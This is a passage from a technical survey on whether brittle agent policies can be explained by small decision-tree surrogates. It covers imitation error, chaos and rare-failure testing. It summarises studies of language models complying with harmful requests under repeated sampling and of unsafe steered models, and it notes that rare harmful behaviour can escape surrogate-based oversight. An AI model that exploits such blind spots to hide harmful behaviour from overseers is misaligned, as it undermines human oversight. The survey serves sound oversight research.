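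Total influence is a better guide to the number of leaves. Sensitivity at an input is at most the length of the path that input follows through the tree. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) averages this bound over inputs to conclude that total influence is at most the tree's average depth, the average number of splits an input passes through. When all inputs are equally likely, the average depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of leaves. An exact tree for a policy with total influence K therefore needs at least 2^K leaves. Parity on 20 features has a total influence of 20, so its exact tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, one for each possible input.

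### How a high flip rate limits fidelity

Overseers rarely need an exact match, so the following derivation shows what a high flip rate implies for an approximate one. Let x be a random input, and let y be the result of randomly changing x in a way that gives y the same distribution as x. For example, if all combinations of features are equally likely, the change could be to flip each feature with probability 1%.

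Now compare a policy π with a surrogate g. Whenever π(x) and π(y) differ, at least one of these must hold:

- π(x) ≠ g(x)
- g(x) ≠ g(y)
- g(y) ≠ π(y)

If none of them held, then π(x) = g(x) = g(y) = π(y), and the policy would not have flipped. The probability that g and π disagree at x is one minus the fidelity, and it is the same at y because x and y have the same distribution. Adding up the three probabilities gives

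flip rate of π ≤ 2 × disagreement + flip rate of g

and therefore

disagreement ≥ (flip rate of π − flip rate of g) / 2

This inequality is elementary and involves no data about agents. *Reconstructing Decision Trees* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2020) uses the same steps in a longer proof, for trees on equally likely inputs. Its formula looks slightly different because each feature is re-drawn at random with probability p, which flips it with probability p/2.

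The inequality is useful because a small tree can't change its answer often. If no feature on x's path changes, y reaches the same leaf. A path in a tree of depth 10 has at most ten features, so when 1% of features flip, the tree changes its answer at most 10% of the time. If the policy changes its action 40% of the time under the same noise, the tree and the policy must disagree on at least 15% of inputs, which limits the tree's fidelity to 85%. At depth 20 the guaranteed disagreement falls to 10%, and at depth 40 the inequality no longer guarantees any. Letting some paths run deeper helps little if the number of leaves stays modest. A tree with 1,000 leaves has an average depth below 10, so it also changes its answer at most 10% of the time.

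A policy must be extremely brittle to have a flip rate of 40% under 1% noise. The flip rate is at most q times the total influence, so inputs must have at least 40 sensitive features on average. Parity on 80 features just reaches a 40% flip rate. A tree of depth 10 leaves at least 70 of those features unchecked on every path, so exactly half of the inputs that reach any given leaf have an odd number of yeses. The tree's fidelity is therefore 50%, well below the 85% that the fidelity inequality permits, which shows how loose that inequality can be.

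Some other policies have no simple surrogate, but the inequality doesn't show this. Consider a policy that a designer fills in by tossing a coin for each combination of 20 facts. At 1% noise it flips only about 9% of the time, because most inputs don't change at all. A tree of depth 10 can flip that often, so the inequality doesn't rule out a surrogate of that size. A separate counting argument rules out a readable surrogate for this policy.

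The inequality applies to any kind of input and any number of actions, but the limit on how often a small tree flips requires yes-or-no features. With a numerical feature, a single split can flip as often as any policy if most inputs lie close to the threshold. For the nearly upright cart-pole, the policy and its one-split tree flip equally often, so the inequality correctly gives zero.

The condition on the random change also matters in practice. When some features are usually off, flipping them at random produces inputs with too many features on. Re-drawing each feature from its own distribution avoids this, provided the features are independent. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) proves that total influence, defined by re-drawing, is still at most the average depth, so a small tree's output still can't flip often. But if a tester corrupts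 inputs in ways the agent never meets in use, the same three steps give a lower bound only on the sum of two disagreement rates, one on ordinary inputs and one on corrupted ones. With flip rates of 40% and 10%, the sum must be at least 30 percentage points, and all of it could come from the corrupted inputs. A high flip rate under artificial noise therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate fails in ordinary use.

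### Stable policies that small trees cannot match

At a flip rate of 5%, the inequality gives no information about trees of depth 10, and policies with that flip rate vary widely in how well such trees can match them. Parity on five features flips 4.8% of the time at 1% noise, and a tree with 32 leaves reproduces it perfectly. Majority on 101 features flips about 5.4% of the time at the same noise level, but no tree of depth 10 can match it on more than about 60% of inputs. After checking ten features, the tree can do no better than predict their majority, which the other 91 often overturn. A tree needs a depth of about 90 to reach 90% fidelity and the full 101 to be exact, since majority has the greatest depth possible, as *On the Quantum Black-Box Complexity of Majority* notes.

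Majority is hard for trees because it spreads the decision evenly across all the features. According to *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017), each feature's influence shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features, and is about 8% with 101 features. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005) prove in *Every decision tree has an influential variable* that if a policy takes its two actions equally often and has an exact tree of depth k, then some feature has an influence of at least 1/k. A balanced policy in which no feature has more than 8% influence therefore needs a tree of depth at least 13. Majority actually needs a much deeper tree, but this bound applies to any balanced policy without a dominant feature.

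Such policies need not be brittle. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) present the "Majority is Stablest" theorem, which implies that majority has essentially the lowest noise sensitivity among rules in which no feature has much influence. Yet small trees approximate majority badly. The rule is still easy to describe in words, and a surrogate that could split on the number of active features would need only one split.

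There is a partial converse, which guarantees a surrogate when total influence is low. It is Friedgut's junta theorem, where a junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. Filmus and Minzer (2026), in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, state it as follows. If all inputs are equally likely and a policy has total influence at most K, then for any ε there is a rule that uses at most

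2^(O(K/ε))

features and disagrees with the policy on at most a share ε of inputs. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor in the exponent. A tree can check just these features, so the tree's size doesn't depend on how many features the policy observes in total. Majority is no exception to this, because its total influence grows with the number of features, from about 8 for 101 features to about 25 for 1,001.

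The theorem gives only a weak guarantee that the rule will be readable. For a total influence of 2 and a fidelity of 90%, K/ε is 20, and if the unspecified constant were 1, the rule could use about a million features.

It also fails when features are rarely on. Suppose a machine has 1,000 independent alarms, each on with probability 1 in 1,000, and the policy is to stop if any alarm is on. The policy stops about 63% of the time, and its total influence, measured by re-drawing features, is only about 0.74. But a tree that checks 300 alarms has the same fidelity as one that always stops. Even when all 300 are off, there is a better than even chance that at least one of the others is on, so "stop" is still the best prediction.

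Filmus and Minzer prove a replacement theorem for this setting, which they reached with help from ChatGPT 6. It uses decision lists instead of trees. A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies determines the action. Low total influence guarantees an accurate list in which each rule requires at most 2^(O(K/ε)) features to be on. For the alarms, one feature per rule is enough: if alarm 1 is on, stop; if alarm 2 is on, stop; and so on. The theorem does not limit the number of rules, but a person can easily understand a thousand rules of this form. So a policy with low influence can have an obvious explanation even if it has no small tree.

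### Robustness to small shifts

Many policies take numbers as input, and such a policy is usually called robust if its action stays the same when all the inputs shift slightly at once. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) ask whether such robustness guarantees a small tree. They study labelled examples with d features, each scaled between −1 and 1. The examples are r-separated if any two with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature. A classifier can then keep each example's label when every feature shifts by less than r.

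Moshkovitz and colleagues show that a tree of depth at most 6d/r, where d is the number of features, can correctly label any set of r-separated examples. With ten features and r = 0.5, the maximum depth is 120. The tree cuts each axis into bins narrow enough that no cell contains examples with both labels. The depth bound doesn't depend on the number of examples, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with d, as it does for the grid that covers a smooth function.

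Parity shows that the exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. In this problem, each feature is −1 or 1, there is an example at every corner of the cube, and the label is whether the number of 1s is odd. Any two corners differ by 2 in some feature, so r = 1, the best separation possible. Yet a tree that beats a coin toss by γ needs at least γ2^d leaves. With 30 features, a tree that is right 60% of the time needs more than 100 million. Robustness to small shifts therefore does not make a classifier simple. A classifier for these examples can give the same answer under every shift smaller than 1, even though flipping any single feature always changes the answer.

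A stronger condition removes d from the bound. Suppose there are weights, with absolute values that add up to 1, for which the weighted sum of features is at least γ for every example with one label and at most −γ for every example with the other. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that some threshold on a single feature then always does better than chance, however much weight each example carries. A standard tree-growing routine can build on these small advantages until the error is at most ε, using about

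(1/ε)^(O(1/γ²))

leaves. This number does not depend on d, but it is enormous when the margin γ is thin. Majority on 101 features meets the condition with equal weights, but some inputs win by a single vote, so γ is 1/101 and 1/γ² is about 10,000. Adding features to the majority rule makes the margin thinner, and d comes back into the bound by that route.

With the same margin, a risk score can be much shorter than a tree, needing only log(1/ε)/γ² conditions, up to a constant. A risk score is a list of conditions with whole-number points, and the total determines the answer. One that Moshkovitz and colleagues fitted to a bank's marketing records starts at −7, adds 4 if the bank has called the customer before, 4 if an employment index has fallen by more than a set amount, and 2 for each of three other conditions. It predicts that the customer will open an account if the total is above zero.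 Moshkovitz and colleagues also prove that their scores withstand small shifts in the input, whereas in a tree a small shift at the top split can send an input into a completely different subtree.

They then checked how close real datasets come to meeting these conditions. For most, deleting fewer than 12% of the examples left the rest separated with r of at least 0.05, and deleting under 7% more, on average, made the two labels separable by a weighted sum. The datasets contain labelled examples, not records of agents. The figures don't explain why small trees often work, since with r = 0.05 and ten features the guaranteed depth is 1,200.

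The deleted examples matter too, because at least some of them lie close to examples with the other label. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) show how much can depend on such cases in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. Suppose a policy takes one action inside a circle and another outside it, and a tree can split along any straight line. If no states lie in a thin ring just outside the circle, a polygon's edges can fit inside the ring, so one tree of fixed depth matches the policy perfectly. Without that gap, a tree can still reach any accuracy on any given distribution of states, but Bressan and colleagues expect the required depth to grow as the states crowd toward the circle.

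Their main theorem allows only two cases when the splits are of a simple kind and trees can approximate the policy at all. Either some fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy, or no formula that gives depth in terms of accuracy works for all distributions. The fixed depth exists whenever trees of some limited depth beat a coin toss by a fixed amount on every distribution. So a policy with no such fixed depth always has some distribution of states on which shallow trees barely beat chance. An agent might avoid those states or spend much of its time among them, as the braking mass does when it travels along its switching curve.

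### Good trees that are hard to find

These theorems all concern whether a small tree exists, and finding it is a separate problem. Practical routines are greedy. They choose the split that looks best now, then repeat the process on each side. Moakhar and colleagues analyse a version that always splits on the most influential feature. If a full tree with 16 leaves matches a policy exactly, they guarantee only that the greedy tree will reach 90% fidelity with at most about 10^23 leaves. Greedy routines usually do far better, but a good general guarantee is unlikely because, as Moakhar and colleagues note, finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is NP-hard. This holds even if the policy can be run on any input.

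Parity is again a simple example. Suppose a policy observes 100 features but acts only on whether exactly one of features 12 and 57 is yes. A tree with four leaves reproduces it. On recorded data, however, neither feature alone predicts the action, so a routine that scores one split at a time has no basis for choosing either. A researcher who can query the policy would quickly find both by flipping features one at a time, since flipping either one always changes the action.

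### Flips confined to rare inputs

Frequent flips under small random changes to yes-or-no features rule out an accurate small tree, but rare flips do not. Suppose a policy follows a tree of depth 5 on 99% of inputs and behaves erratically on the remaining 1%. The tree has a fidelity of at least 99%, however often the policy flips within that 1%. The policy's overall flip rate also stays low. When 1% of features flip, the same inequality limits that rate to 5% + 2 × 1% = 7%, compared with the 5% that a policy following the tree everywhere might reach.

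Such a policy would therefore have an acceptable surrogate, even if all its dangerous behavior occurred in the erratic 1%. This goes against the selection effect the conjecture predicts. Theory supports the conjecture's first claim for policies that are brittle across much of their input, but a policy that fails only in rare states can look both stable and well explained. How much harm it can do depends on how often its own actions lead it into those states.

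## Theory of sequential decisions: small disagreements and rare failures

Fidelity measures agreement one decision at a time, but an agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects which state comes next. Suppose a surrogate has 99.9% fidelity, so it disagrees with its policy on 0.1% of decisions, independently at each step. The chance that the two agree for 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the surrogate would differ from the policy at least once in about 63% of runs of that length.

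In practice, disagreements are rarely independent, because consecutive states resemble each other. At this fidelity, a run of 1,000 steps contains one mismatch on average. A surrogate could produce that average by making exactly one mistake in every run, or by being wrong at every step of one run in a thousand and right in all the others. How much a mismatch matters depends on whether the surrogate controls the agent or only predicts its actions.

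### When the surrogate is in control

Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's behaviour. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the model to a record of the expert's states and actions. Distilling a network into a tree from recorded play is behaviour cloning with the network as the expert.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on what can go wrong. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a run lasts T steps, and the surrogate disagrees with the policy in a share ε of the states that the policy visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

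J(surrogate) ≤ J(policy) + T²ε

The reasoning is short:

1. Until they first disagree, the surrogate goes through the same states as the policy would.
2. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most Tε.
3. After a disagreement, the surrogate may reach states that its training data never covered. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most T.

Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound on extra cost, which is 1,000 when T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%. No run can cost more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. To lower the bound to 10, the surrogate would have to disagree at most once in 100,000 decisions.

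Errors do compound like this in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one output at a time, using its own last output as input. In a yes-or-no sequence where each output depends on the one before, a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake reverses it. If the model errs 0.1% of the time when its input is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 expected mistakes in 1,000 steps. If the input were correct at every step, the expected number would be one.

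The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Applied to a surrogate, it works as follows:

1. Run the policy, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the policy what it would do in those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Fit a new surrogate to all the data, and repeat from step 2.

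The surrogate therefore learns what to do in the states its own mistakes lead to. Labelling these states is laborious when the expert is a person but takes almost no effort when it is a network.

Now let ε be the disagreement on the states that the surrogate itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the policy takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which is 2 when T = 1,000, ε = 0.1% and u = 2. For a nearly upright pole, u is small because the next push can correct a single wrong one. But if a wrong action is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

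DAgger also can't make a small tree more expressive. Its guarantee depends on how well the best permitted surrogate could do on all the states collected. If the policy flips so often that the flip-rate inequality implies every small tree must disagree with it, collecting better data doesn't help.

### A smooth policy that imitators fail to follow

The T²ε bound treats each decision as a match or a mismatch. When an action is a number, such as a force, an imitator almost never matches it exactly, so the size of the error matters. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can become large even if the policy is smooth and the system it controls recovers from small disturbances.

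They assume a very stable system, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. For some constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, a disturbance of size d leaves a difference of at most Cρ^t·d after t steps. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, at most about a third of it remains after ten steps. This holds both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner has only n recorded demonstrations, isn't given the system's dynamics, and can't experiment.

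Under these assumptions there are families of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to the order of some small number ε_n. Yet every method that returns a smooth, deterministic imitator has, on at least one problem in the family, an error when it runs of at least a constant times

min(1.05^T·ε_n, 1/(ML²))

where L and M limit how steep and how curved the imitator may be. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The second term is a cap, which is lower for imitators that are allowed to be rougher.

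The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look identical in the demonstrations. Each system's state has two coordinates, x and y, and the demonstrations show how the expert responds to y but not how it responds to x. Copying the response to y removes a link between the coordinates that had kept system A stable. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies any displacement in x by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B, where a is the strength of the imitator's own response to x. The expert knows which system it is in and cancels the displacement at once, with a = −1.5 in A and a = 0.875 in B. The imitator must choose a without knowing which system it is in. The two multipliers differ by 2.375, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and the displacement grows exponentially in at least one system. An ordinary learning error at the first step causes the initial displacement.

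Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated system of this kind. As behaviour cloning trained for longer, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its error in actual runs rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than every trained imitator, because the system is stable enough to recover from noise. Imitators that sampled actions from a more flexible learned distribution did better than plain behaviour cloning, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved performance further.

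These results apply less directly to surrogate trees. The exponential bound for stable systems assumes a smooth imitator without memory, but a tree's output jumps at every threshold. When actions come from a short list, such as left and right, errors compound at most polynomially in the number of steps. An overseer who can query the policy away from its usual path can also find out how it responds to x, so the theorem is more worrying for an overseer who has only logs of someone else's agent.

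Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, which also covers trees, for systems that are unstable without control. The error of any type of imitator can grow like 2^T·ε_n, up to a fixed cap, even though the expert keeps the system stable. The theorem requires at least 61 dimensions for a run of 1,000 steps, so it doesn't cover cart-pole. If the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, however, ordinary behaviour cloning by a smooth imitator avoids exponential growth in error.

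The expert in these theorems isn't brittle, so a surrogate can fail in use for reasons unrelated to brittleness, even if it scores well on recorded states.

### When the surrogate only makes forecasts

Errors don't compound this way if the policy stays in control and the surrogate predicts only its next action from the state the agent has actually reached. A wrong prediction doesn't affect the agent's state, so it doesn't make later predictions less accurate. At 0.1% disagreement, an overseer who watches 1,000 decisions should expect one wrong prediction.

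When a surrogate forecasts many steps ahead, each action it predicts determines the next predicted state. Its mistakes can therefore compound, just as they would if it chose the actions in a real run.

Even a perfect surrogate can forecast poorly over many steps if the overseer knows the starting state only approximately. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained agents on simulated control tasks with three standard algorithms, then moved the starting state by 0.0001 and measured how fast the new trajectory separated from the original. They report the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a small gap between trajectories grows. After t steps, the gap is about e^(λt) times its initial size. If the exponent is negative, the trajectories converge. If it is positive but the trajectories stay within a limited region, the system is chaotic.

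All three algorithms produced chaos in the more complex tasks, in which a two-legged figure stands, walks or runs and a cheetah runs. Without any control the exponent was zero, so the chaos came from the trained agents' interaction with the simulated bodies. On the simpler tasks, which included cart-pole, two of the algorithms gave converging trajectories, while the third, Dreamer V3, gave mild chaos. Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer's training that discourages diverging futures. The exponents imply roughly how long a gap of 0.0001 takes to grow to 1:

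| Task | Exponent | Steps | Exponent with penalty | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 370 | 0.023 | 399 |
| Cheetah run | 0.034 | 273 | 0.028 | 325 |
| Walker walk | 0.161 | 57 | 0.141 | 66 |
| Walker stand | 0.169 | 55 | 0.065 | 141 |

Measuring the starting state more precisely helps little. In the walking task without the penalty, a hundredfold increase in precision extends the forecast by only about 29 steps. The penalty left average reward about the same or slightly higher in most tasks. However, it didn't remove the chaos, and in a harder cart-pole task it increased the exponent.

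A policy can produce chaotic trajectories and still be easy to imitate. In the doubling task that Dong and colleagues designed, an agent that always takes action 0 has a perfect one-line surrogate, yet any small gap between two states doubles at each step. Chaos limits the prediction of exact trajectories, but an overseer may still be able to predict that a pole will stay up, since Dreamer's chaotic cart-pole trajectories kept circling within a region of high reward. In the walking task, however, even the total reward was unpredictable. Young and Pugeault found that it differed greatly between runs whose starting angles were less than a thousandth of a degree apart.

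### Critical states

A run's outcome often depends on what the agent does in a few critical states, where the wrong action costs far more than usual. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, make this precise using action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and continues from there. A state s is critical if

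(highest value of Q(s, a)) − (average of Q(s, a) over all actions) > a chosen threshold

Acting at random in such a state would be much worse than acting well. If two actions are worth 100 and 99, choosing at random is worse than choosing the better one by 0.5 on average. If they are worth 100 and 0, it is worse by 50. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on an empty motorway, where a small change of speed hardly matters. The choice of action matters much more when a vehicle in front brakes hard.

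Criticality is different from brittleness. When a pole is nearly upright, a balancing policy may flip constantly between pushing left and right, but either push is almost equally good, so the state isn't very critical. In an emergency, a car's policy may still brake after any small change to its input, so it isn't brittle there, even though the state is highly critical.

Action values also show exactly how much a surrogate's mistakes lower the return. In one part of their proof, Ross and colleagues write the difference in return between the expert and an imitator as a sum over the steps of the run. Each term is the average amount by which the imitator's action is worse than the expert's in the states that the imitator visits. Two surrogates that each disagree with the policy once per run aren't equally good if one's mistake lowers the return by 0.01 and the other's lowers it by 200. For this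 reason, the tree-extraction algorithm VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake would lower the return more.

Huang and colleagues propose showing people what a policy does in its critical states, because a passenger can't learn from a summary such as "a million miles without an accident" which situations the car can't handle. They tested such displays on 72 participants using the video game Pong. Participants who saw a wrong action in a critical state trusted the policy significantly less than those who saw only correct ones. But when the display left out a critical state that the policy had failed to recognise, trust ratings didn't fall significantly. The policy's own estimates determine which states count as critical, so the display will omit any danger the agent has never learned about, and people may not notice.

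### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a tester compares a surrogate with its policy in 20,000 independent states and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^20,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.00015, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only higher rates. An agent that makes ten million decisions could still disagree with its surrogate about 1,500 times. In general, if n tests find no disagreement, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in ten million decisions would take about 30 million such tests.

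The limit is also too low if the test states aren't independent. If the 20,000 states come from 20 runs, and the states within each run are so alike that the surrogate gets all of them right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to 20 observations and the true rate could be as high as 14%.

Now suppose that a policy does something harmful in one state in 100,000, and that its surrogate matches it in every other state but omits the harmful behavior. The surrogate's fidelity is 99.999%, and there is an 82% chance that a test on 20,000 independent states contains no harmful case. Over ten million decisions, the agent acts harmfully about 100 times. The surrogate's training data probably contains few or no harmful cases, so a small tree is unlikely to include a leaf for them.

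Trained agents do fail this rarely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand, and the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the training took, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. When they compared 50 versions of an agent by random testing, 36 never failed, so the tests couldn't rank those 36 against each other. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out that people use language models at such a scale that events nobody saw during development can become prominent.

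### Aiming the tests

These limits apply to tests on randomly chosen states, and a tester who knows where to look can do much better. Agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those early failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, then tested the finished agent under those conditions. The typical search found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

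*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate that probability from a biased search. If a tester draws a condition 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure found there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as every kind of failure has some chance of appearing in the search. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed about 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three.

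Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where the randomness lies in the output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. To estimate such rates with fewer samples, they altered each model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled from that, and reweighted the results. This matched the estimates from direct sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording doesn't guarantee a low rate for others.

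Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model fine-tuned to write secure code. Two thousand outputs typically contained no failures, so a sample of that size could not give a failure rate. They reversed the effect of the fine-tuning and kept going in the same direction until failures became common. They then measured how quickly the failure rate changed and extrapolated back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs per measurement, 37 of their 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, at rates as low as a few in 100,000.

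None of these studies measures disagreement between a surrogate and a policy, but importance sampling works for any event a tester can recognise. A tester can easily recognise a mismatch in a critical state by running both models on that state and comparing their actions.

The main weakness is that the search may rarely produce some kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse. Reichherzer and colleagues report a case in which none of the original model's failures appeared among those of the amplified version, and reweighting gave an estimate that was 1.3% of the true rate. Their extrapolation gave 131% of the true rate in the same case, but only 12% in another. Uesato and colleagues' method also fails if the finished agent goes wrong in ways that its weaker predecessors never did. *Weighted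 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the unaltered model and generates more continuations of partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, but this still requires a way to identify those answers.

Another approach is to forecast rare failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if no sampled answer was harmful. They fit a line to transformed values of the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Someone testing a surrogate could similarly record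 how close each state came to a disagreement, for instance by measuring how narrowly the policy preferred its chosen action.

Applying the same focus to a surrogate's training data can make it more accurate on critical states but less accurate on ordinary ones. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, illustrate this with a small classification task that has one general rule and ten regions of exceptions. They trained the same network on two sets of 110 examples, each with ten exceptional examples and a hundred ordinary ones. The first set covered all ten exceptional regions but only one ordinary region, while the second covered all the ordinary regions but only one exceptional region. On the nine exceptional regions missing from the second set, the network was 77% accurate when trained on the first set and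 45% when trained on the second. On ordinary cases, it was 71% accurate when trained on the first set and 92% when trained on the second. For their robots, He and colleagues therefore keep the original policy alongside a specialist trained on risky situations, and use a learned risk score to choose between them. An overseer could likewise fit one tree to ordinary states and another to critical ones, but would then also need to understand the rule that switches between them.

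## Experiments comparing robust and ordinary models

Some brittle policies provably have no small surrogate, but the proofs don't show how often trained models are like that. Researchers can get a better idea by training several models on the same task, making some less brittle than others, and checking which are easier to copy or explain. They have run such experiments on image classifiers. With agents, they have made policies smoother but don't seem to have checked whether readable surrogates then fit better.

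### Copying image classifiers

In a model extraction attack, someone who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs trains a copy of it, which is distillation without the owner's permission. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) asked whether making a model robust makes it easier to extract.

The experiments used classifiers trained on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN). The digit classifier was a small convolutional network. The other two were ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker knew neither the networks' designs nor their training images. To copy the digit classifier, the attacker sent it pictures of clothes and trained a LeNet network to reproduce the probabilities it returned.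 To copy the other two, the attacker sent ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained a VGG-16 network on the outputs. The largest budget was 50,000 queries.

Khaled and colleagues made the robust versions by adversarial training. They altered the training images slightly, in ways chosen to make the network misclassify them, then added the altered images to the training set and trained again. They used two methods to alter the images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several such steps while keeping the total change within a limit.

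They measured agreement, which is fidelity on the original model's test images. For SVHN, the percentages were as follows.

| Original model | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 | 72.0 | 84.8 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 59.7 | 72.6 | 86.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 61.4 | 76.8 | 86.9 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 61.9 | 76.0 | 84.6 |
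| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 59.7 | 72.6 | 85.2 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 87.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| PGD, ε = 0.15 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 85.5 |

The robust models were nearly always easier to copy, but their advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. The advantage, averaged over the eight robust models, was 4.8 percentage points at 15,000 queries, 3.5 at 25,000 and 1.3 at 50,000. This suggests that robust models mainly take less data to copy, and that the best possible copy may be about equally good for robust and ordinary models. The experiment doesn't settle this, because agreement was still rising for every model when the queries ran out.

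All nine original models classified between 96.1% and 96.5% of the test images correctly, so differences in accuracy don't explain the results. However, for both methods and at every budget, agreement peaked at an ε of 0.05 or 0.10 and was lower at 0.15, so it didn't rise steadily with the strength of the adversarial training. The table gives a single figure for each setting, without error bars. At ε = 0.03, the FGSM and PGD results have the same accuracy and agreement to two decimal places at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which suggests a copying error.

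Robust models may also be easier to copy for a reason unrelated to brittleness. The copies learned from the probabilities that the original models returned, and adversarial training changes those probabilities. If the changed probabilities are more informative, a copy learns more from each query. A tree fitted only to an agent's chosen actions wouldn't get this benefit.

The copies are themselves neural networks, with far too many parameters for anyone to read. Even when a model is robust and easy for another network to copy, there may be no small decision tree that approximates it, as the parity problem of Moshkovitz and colleagues shows.

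Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of robust models were more robust than copies of ordinary ones. A copy may therefore preserve some information about how brittle the original is. But they suggest that the difference may be partly due to their test, which used images they had altered to fool the originals.

### Clearer gradients and shorter explanations

Other researchers have asked whether robust networks are easier to explain without a surrogate. A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is an attribution, which scores each pixel's contribution. The simplest attributions use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. For ordinary networks, a picture of these scores, called a saliency map, often looks like noise.

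Adversarially trained networks tend to produce maps that better match what people see in the image. According to the tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021), researchers first described this as an "unexpected benefit" of adversarial training, and later work attributed it to robustness in general. Networks trained against changes with a limited total size (the ℓ2 norm) were better at highlighting important features, while those trained against changes with a limit on each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) were better at identifying unimportant ones.

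*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures how many features an explanation needs. On standard image datasets, adversarial training with a limit on how much each pixel could change gave much sparser attributions, meaning more scores were close to zero. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly fell. The attributions were also sparser than those from ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty, a standard way to get sparse models by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values.

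A model with one layer is enough to see why this might happen. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who can shift every input by ε can change the total by up to

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

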